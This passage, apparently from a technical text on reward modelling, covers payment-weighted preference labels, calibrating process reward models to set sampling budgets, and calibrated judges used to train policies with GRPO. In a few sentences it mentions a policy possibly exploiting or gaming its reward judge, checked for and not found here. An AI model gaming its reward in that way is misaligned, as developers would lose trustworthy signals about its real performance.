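People can agree on a choice that hardly matters to them, as with the typo in an email. Bakshi and colleagues found a related problem in 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry scores predicted. Similar answers differ in only a few details, so people can choose firmly between them even if little is at stake.

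Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method can always find the best policy from rankings of responses alone. Suppose one policy is better on a medical prompt and another is better on a poetry prompt. Two developers agree on the better response to each prompt, but one cares more about medicine and the other about poetry. Their labels are identical, so any method will give both developers the same policy, which will be wrong for one of them.

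To measure importance, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for over 25,000 pairs. The labelers reported that this took 6 to 10 percent longer than an ordinary choice. Some people name large sums more freely than others, so the researchers divided each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation. This makes the scales comparable if the labelers see similar prompts, but if one labeler saw only important prompts, it would also shrink real differences in importance.

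Whitfill and Slocum trained a version of DPO to make score gaps match the payments. On new pairs, its squared error in predicting payments was 56 percent lower than that of ordinary DPO. Part of this improvement was expected, since ordinary DPO doesn't learn its scores in units of payment. In a more informative test, labelers compared two policies that differed on only three prompts. They liked the policy favoured by the payment method at least as much as the alternative in 90 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83 percent for the policy favoured by ordinary DPO.

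In full training on the human labels, both methods favoured the preferred response in about 51 percent of new pairs. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted the pairs by payment, the new method scored 56.7 percent and ordinary DPO 52.8 percent. On pairs that differed only in style, ordinary DPO did better, with 66.7 percent against 55.6. The payments had shifted training toward differences that people valued more, although the sums were hypothetical.

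## Scores as probabilities of success

When a program can check whether an answer is right or wrong, a developer doesn't need people to rate it or say how much they would pay for a better one. These correctness labels give the scores a fixed zero. The developer can then train a reward model for outcome calibration, so that about 80 percent of the responses it scores 0.8 are correct. Best-of-N doesn't require calibration to choose among existing responses, but a calibrated probability can help the developer decide how many responses to draw and can serve as the reward in training.

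### The chance that an unfinished solution succeeds

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the finished answer. Developers often read the score as the probability that the solution will reach the right answer if the language model continues from that step. Park, Greenewald and colleagues tested this interpretation on competition mathematics in *Know What You Don't Know* (2025).

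To estimate the true chance of success, they had a language model write eight solutions to each problem. They cut each solution off after every step and had the same model complete each partial solution eight times. If three of the eight completions reach the right answer, the estimated chance is 3/8. With only eight completions the estimate is rough, since a partial solution with a true chance of 10 percent gets no correct completion 43 percent of the time. The method also takes a lot of compute, since 500 problems require 320,000 completions if solutions average ten steps.

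Process reward models usually overestimated the chance of success. The main one tested, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored partial solutions written by six language models. Its expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH500, the set of 500 competition problems, and from 0.24 to 0.51 on 60 harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics examination.

No single score for a partial solution could be right for all six language models, because a strong model may nearly always reach the correct answer from a point where a weak one nearly always fails. The process reward model's input is only the text and doesn't identify the model that will continue it, so its scores need to be calibrated for a particular language model.

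### From a probability to a number of samples

Suppose each new solution is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $N$ are wrong with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one correct solution reaches a target $C$ when

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. To reach 95 percent, a problem with $p = 0.5$ needs 5 samples and a problem with $p = 0.1$ needs 29. If the reward model predicts 0.5 when the truth is 0.1, the developer draws 5 samples and has only a 41 percent chance of a correct one.

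A prediction that is right on average can also lead to too few samples. If half the problems scored 0.5 have a true chance of success of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the score is perfectly calibrated. But 5 samples produce a correct solution for only 70 percent of these problems, because the hard half needs far more.

Park and colleagues therefore predict a cautious value, one that the true chance exceeds about 90 percent of the time. They use quantile regression. For a quantile level $\alpha$, a prediction $\hat p$ and a measured success rate $\tilde p$, the loss is

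$$\alpha \max(0,\ \tilde p - \hat p) + (1-\alpha)\max(0,\ \hat p - \tilde p)$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss is 0.18 for a prediction that is 0.2 too high and 0.02 for one that is 0.2 too low. Raising the prediction slightly adds $1-\alpha$ per unit to the loss for each case below it and subtracts $\alpha$ per unit for each case above it. These changes cancel when a share $\alpha$ of the cases lies below the prediction, so the $\alpha$-quantile minimizes the total loss.

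One way to calibrate a process reward model is to give it a new output layer that predicts the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the probability of success, and fine-tune it with a small number of extra parameters. Simpler methods, such as temperature scaling, adjust every score with the same function. These often worked for weak language models, whose chances of success the reward model consistently overestimated, but they typically failed on AIME. A fine-tuned model can also take into account the type of problem and how far the solution has progressed.

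On AIME, the average ECE of the median prediction fell from 0.38 to 0.07. Some of this drop was easy to achieve because the language models rarely solved these problems, so a prediction near zero was usually about right. Park and colleagues also report a version of ECE that gives every bin equal weight, however few predictions it contains. The average for this version fell only from 0.41 to 0.23, so the less common predictions were still poorly calibrated.

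### What adaptive budgets saved

For best-of-N, Park and colleagues chose the number of samples for each problem before generating any, using only the predicted chance of success on that problem. They used the 10th percentile of that prediction, a target of 99 percent and a limit of 64 samples. The original process reward model then chose among the samples. The table gives the results on MATH500, with the ECE of the median prediction before and after the repair.

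| Language model | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy, one sample | Accuracy, best-of-64 | Accuracy, adaptive budget | Average samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 22.6% | 47.6% | 46.2% | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 46.6% | 64.4% | 62.2% | 23 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.16 | 0.14 | 69.7% | 76.6% | 75.4% | 16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 79.9% | 85.4% | 83.7% | 15 |
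| R1-Llama 8B | 0.13 | 0.09 | 67.3% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 22 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 75.6% | 86.4% | 85.7% | 20 |

The adaptive budgets used 36 to 77 percent fewer samples and lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points. Without the repair, the same rule drew about one sample per problem and was no more accurate than a single answer. The reward model must therefore have given almost every problem at least a 99 percent chance of success before the solution began. This may be because it learned to detect mistakes, and an empty solution contains none.

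The unrepaired model is therefore a weak baseline. A fixed budget of 23 samples would use as much compute as the adaptive budget did for Llama 3.1 8B, and might be nearly as accurate, because best-of-N gains shrink as N grows. The better argument for adapting the budget is that nobody knows the right fixed budget for a new set of problems. The adaptive rule drew about a quarter as many samples on the easiest MATH500 problems as on the hardest.

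On AIME it used 91 to 100 percent of the full budget, so it saved little. Accuracy fell from 26.7 to 18.0 percent for one language model and rose from 11.7 to 18.9 percent for another. Most of that difference is probably chance, since the number of samples was nearly the same and there were only 60 problems.

Accuracy is far below the 99 percent target partly because the limit of 64 samples is too low for any problem with a chance of success below about 7 percent per sample. The formula also guarantees only that a correct solution is among the samples. The reward model still has to pick it, and calibration can't help with that choice, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. Their theorem likewise covers only the chance of drawing a correct solution. With no limit on samples and test problems like the calibration problems, that chance is at least $C(1-\tilde\alpha)$, where $\tilde\alpha$ is at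 least $\alpha$. With their settings, this lower bound is at most 89 percent.

Scores for unfinished solutions matter more in beam search. The standard version in these experiments keeps eight partial solutions, extends each by one step in eight ways, and keeps the eight highest-scoring results of the 64. Park and colleagues varied the number of extensions according to the lowest predicted chance of success among the partial solutions. On MATH500, this reduced computation by 1 to 63 percent. Accuracy changed by about a point or less for four models but rose from 70.2 to 85.4 percent for R1-Llama and from 82.8 to 87.4 percent for R1-Qwen. A smaller pool contains fewer bad steps that a flawed score could rank too highly, which could explain the gains, but the experiment doesn't test this.

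Park and colleagues gave the hardest problems the largest budgets. A developer could instead abstain from answering those problems or send them to a stronger model, much as Rho and Lee do when no response passes their acceptability threshold.

### Predicting the whole distribution

Quantile regression needs its levels fixed in advance and trains each one separately, so the predicted 60th percentile can come out below the 50th, which is impossible for real percentiles. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, May 2026) proposes learning the whole quantile curve at once with conditional optimal transport.

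Optimal transport rearranges one distribution into another with the least total movement. For distributions of single numbers, this preserves order, moving the lowest tenth of one to the lowest tenth of the other, and so on. The resulting map is the quantile function, which never decreases. Ma and colleagues train a network to produce this map from the process reward model's internal activations, so a developer can get any percentile without retraining.

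The sample budget can then use every percentile. If $p_1, \dots, p_M$ are evenly spaced percentiles of the predicted chance, the rule picks the smallest $N$ for which

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(1-(1-p_m)^N\big) \ge C$$

For the problems with a chance of success of either 0.9 or 0.1, this gives 22 samples at a 95 percent target. Using the average chance gives 5 samples, and using the cautious value gives 29.

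With the Qwen process reward model, the method cut ECE by an average of 70 percent on MATH500 and 52 percent on AIME, compared with 47 and 25 percent for quantile regression. The AIME errors still averaged 0.32, and the MATH500 figures include data used for training. The quantile regression in this comparison trained only a linear layer on fixed activations, whereas Park and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model, so the comparison doesn't show that optimal transport beats their version.

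How well the correction works depends on how good the process reward model was to begin with. With an older model, Math-Shepherd, optimal transport worsened ECE on AIME by 48 percent on average, and quantile regression by 56 percent. For solutions by R1-Qwen, optimal transport raised ECE from 0.22 to 0.55. A developer who fits a correction on moderately hard problems should test it on much harder ones before relying on it there.

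### A judge that returns a probability

An inaccurate probability wastes computation or leaves a solvable problem unsolved during sampling, but during training it changes the policy. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a policy on predicted probabilities of correctness and measured whether those probabilities stayed calibrated as the policy changed. Both work at FuturixAI, which built the judge they tested.

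The judge is a 26-billion-parameter model initialized from a Qwen language model. Its input is a problem, a response, a question such as whether the final answer is correct, and a list of options. A trained output layer turns the model's last internal activation into a probability for each option. The judge generates no text and is not given the reference answer. Two further steps convert its probability into a reward.

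**Averaging over option orders.** Language models often favour an option because of its position in the list, so the researchers ask the question twice, once with "correct" listed first and once with it listed last, and average the two probabilities. If the judge gives "correct" a probability of 0.70 in one order and 0.60 in the other, the average is 0.65.

**Fitting two parameters.** They then convert the average $p$ into the reward

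$$r = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

and choose $a$ and $b$ to best predict the correctness of 1,024 labelled answers to mathematics problems. The answers come from the public data of Frick and colleagues, and four language models other than the policy wrote them. The fit gave $a = 1.04$ and $b = -0.56$, so 0.65 becomes 0.52. Both parameters then stay fixed throughout training.

Since $a$ is positive, the fit keeps the responses in the same order, but it can correct scores that are generally too high or too low. Bradley–Terry scores need this correction too. When Agnihotri and Kapoor passed a Skywork reward model's raw scores through the logistic function, the resulting probabilities implied that 90 percent of answers were correct, but only 47 percent were.

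With 100 labels for each method, the decision judge had a better Brier score on single answers than the Skywork model (0.184 against 0.217). The Skywork model did better on two of the three benchmarks that involve choosing between responses, including RewardBench 2. That task is closer to its training, which used 26 million preference pairs.

### Training on the judge's probabilities

The policy, a small open model called Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 5,584 mathematics problems for 100 steps. Agnihotri and Kapoor used GRPO rather than PPO, in the Dr. GRPO form, which omits division by the standard deviation, so the size of the gaps between probabilities affected the update. The policy generated eight responses to each problem, and the KL coefficient was 0.001.

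They repeated the training with other rewards and kept everything else the same. One run used the answer key, and another used coin flips, because earlier work had found that Qwen models can improve even with random rewards. A third run used a softmax judge, which was the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model without the decision training. This model answers by assigning probabilities to the option letters as its next word. They gave it the same prompt, averaging and two-parameter fit.

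| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 | Gain in points | ECE during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | | |
| Random | 72.8% | 0.65 | |
| Softmax judge | 75.5% | 3.35 | 0.141 |
| Decision judge | 76.8% | 4.65 | 0.074 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 4.75 | |

The policy improved about as much when trained with rewards from the decision judge as with rewards from the answer key (the 95 percent interval for the difference is −1.8 to 1.5 points). It barely improved with random rewards, so the gain came from information in the reward.

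The researchers measured ECE on the 25,600 responses that each policy wrote during training. The decision judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's real accuracy throughout, with no sign that the policy had learned to exploit the judge. Responses grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens, but they grew by nearly the same amount when the answer key provided the reward, so the judge wasn't simply rewarding length.

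A judge with 26 billion parameters may be able to solve most of the problems that a policy with 1.7 billion parameters attempts. If so, scoring the policy's answers is much like comparing them with the judge's own. Agnihotri and Kapoor acknowledge that the benefit may come largely from a strong model teaching a weak one, and they haven't tested larger policies or other subjects.

### Did calibration cause the gain?

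The policy trained with the decision judge scored 1.3 points higher than the one trained with the less calibrated softmax judge. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to 3.1, and each policy was trained only once. Two evaluations of the same saved policy differed by almost a point. Agnihotri and Kapoor make no claim about which judge trains the better policy.

Even a clear difference wouldn't isolate the effect of calibration, because the decision judge also ranked the responses better, and better ranking alone could produce a better policy. In groups with one correct answer out of eight, the decision judge gave that answer the highest score 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the softmax judge.

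ECE is also a poor measure of how useful a judge's scores are for GRPO. A judge that scores every response 0.1 too low has an ECE of about 0.1, but GRPO removes this error completely when it subtracts the group average. Part of the softmax judge's error was of this kind, since its average reward was 0.09 to 0.13 too low. Conversely, if the policy solves a problem 30 percent of the time and a judge gives every response to it 0.3, the judge is perfectly calibrated on that problem, but all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing.

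A cleaner experiment would distort the decision judge's probabilities with an increasing function that makes them uncalibrated, then train one policy on the original probabilities and another on the distorted ones. The ranking would be the same in both cases, so any reliable difference between the policies would come from the sizes of the scores.

Better rewards could make only a limited difference, because in 57 percent of the training groups all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong. In those groups, the policy got little usable signal from either judge.

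### Problems the policy mostly fails

GRPO learns nothing from an answer key when every response in a group is wrong, but a judge can still give higher rewards to responses that went wrong later. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested this on 1,758 problems that the policy, before training, solved in at most three of eight attempts.

They asked the judge which step contained the first error. The probabilities give the expected share of steps completed before it, which they call progress. In a four-step solution whose first error is equally likely to be in step 3 or step 4, progress is halfway between 2/4 and 3/4, or 0.625. The reward was

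$$r + (1-r) \times 0.5 \times \text{progress}$$

where $r$ is the calibrated probability that the final answer is correct. If $r$ is 0.2 for this solution, its reward is 0.45.

They used repeated completion, as Park and colleagues did, to check whether the judge found real errors. For each of 800 failed solutions, the policy started from just before the step the judge had flagged, and again from just after it. It succeeded 13.3 percent of the time when starting before the step and 6.9 percent when starting after it. For steps picked at random, the two rates were about the same.

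After 50 training steps, accuracy on MATH500 was 74.1 percent with this reward and 75.3 percent with the answer key. A hybrid reward, which gave a full point to answers that matched the key and half their progress to wrong ones, reached 75.7 percent. The three results do not differ significantly.

The judge became overconfident on these problems, giving the policy's answers an average probability of 0.28 when only 17 percent were correct. Among the labelled answers used to set $a$ and $b$, 36 percent had been correct. If only this share had changed, the odds of a correct answer at any given score would have fallen to 0.36 times their earlier value, and a response scored 0.5 would have a 27 percent chance of being correct. The same reasoning can explain why the judge was slightly underconfident on the full training set, where the policy succeeded much more often. A fixed correction can therefore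 become out of date even when the policy simply improves.

Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the weaker result to the overconfidence and suggest refitting the two parameters on about a hundred hard answers. That should correct the average probability, but it may not help the policy. Multiplying the odds by 0.36 would lower a correct answer's probability from 0.70 to 0.46 and a wrong answer's from 0.30 to 0.13, shrinking the gap between them by about a fifth. The judge gave 35 percent of the correct answers a probability below 0.5, and no refit of this sort can make it better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

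The correction for mathematics carried over fairly well to general knowledge and instruction-following, with an ECE of about 0.07 on each. It did worst on code, with an ECE of 0.14. Only 74 percent of the programs that the judge scored above 0.9 were correct, probably because the judge read the programs without running them. The code tasks were the same short Python tasks on which best-of-N failed for six reward models. Fitting the correction's parameters to 100 labelled programs reduced the ECE on code to 0.09.

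### Rubrics and comparisons instead of a separate reward model

Several developers of large models have stopped training a separate network to score essays, advice and other work with no answer key. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek describes replacing scalar reward models with a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. A generative reward model is a language model that reasons about a response before judging it against a written rubric. The policy itself acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to write. DeepSeek reports that this gives robust scores and needs few human annotations.

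*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using a model to judge its own answers. Taking the majority of six judgements raised the model's average on RewardBench from 87.0 to 89.6. Reasoning improved most, from 84.3 to 89.2, while ordinary chat did not improve. Voting removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but not those the model makes every time. It also takes six times as much compute as a single judgement.

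Moonshot's Kimi K2 model judges its own responses by comparing them in pairs against rubrics that cover general values, known ways of gaming the reward, and the needs of particular tasks. During training, Moonshot keeps updating the judge on problems with checkable answers. This ties its judgement to known results, though being right about mathematics doesn't guarantee good judgement of a short story. *Kimi K3* (2026) introduced a much larger successor, with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, its judge writes a rubric and then ranks the candidates in a tournament of two-way comparisons.

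These methods still have to give the training algorithm numbers. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which concerns long research reports, gives formulas for two simple ways to produce them. One scores a response on each criterion from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average. The other compares every pair of responses to a prompt and uses each response's share of wins as its score.

With a rubric, the gaps between scores depend on the weights. Suppose correctness has a weight of 3, and good sources and clear writing have a weight of 1 each. A response that is only correct scores 0.6, and a wrong one with good sources and clear writing scores 0.4. If all three weights are equal, the wrong response scores 0.67 and the correct one 0.33. The developer can see and change the weights, which is much harder with a network trained on preferences. But a score of 0.6 does not mean a 60 percent chance of success,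 and if one prompt has a stricter rubric than another, their scores may not be comparable.

A response's share of wins behaves like a quantile reward. If the judge always prefers the better response, four responses get 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, however much they differ in quality. If the judge is inconsistent and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each of the three wins half its comparisons, so the policy learns nothing from them.

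The average share of wins is always one half, however good or bad the responses are, so it can't show whether the policy is improving. The best of eight useless answers can still earn the full reward. Comparing every pair also takes many judge calls, especially if the judge sees each pair in both orders. A knockout tournament takes fewer but gives less information about the responses that lose early.

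A judge that writes out its reasoning is slower still. Agnihotri and Kapoor estimate that a judge that samples 8 to 32 written critiques per answer has to generate 10 to 100 times as much text as one that reads each answer once or twice. Scoring with their own judge still took 146 of the 340 seconds in each training step.

Using the policy as its own judge avoids the need for a second network, but the judge is likely to accept false claims that the policy has learned. The judge also changes at every update, so a correction fitted at the start of training may not hold at the end. Agnihotri and Kapoor note that DeepSeek and Moonshot don't report whether their judges' scores are calibrated, and that Moonshot's developers listed better handling of calibrated uncertainty as future work for K2. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds similar criteria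 in the training of other large models, including GLM-5 and Qwen3, but notes that developers often document them only in part.
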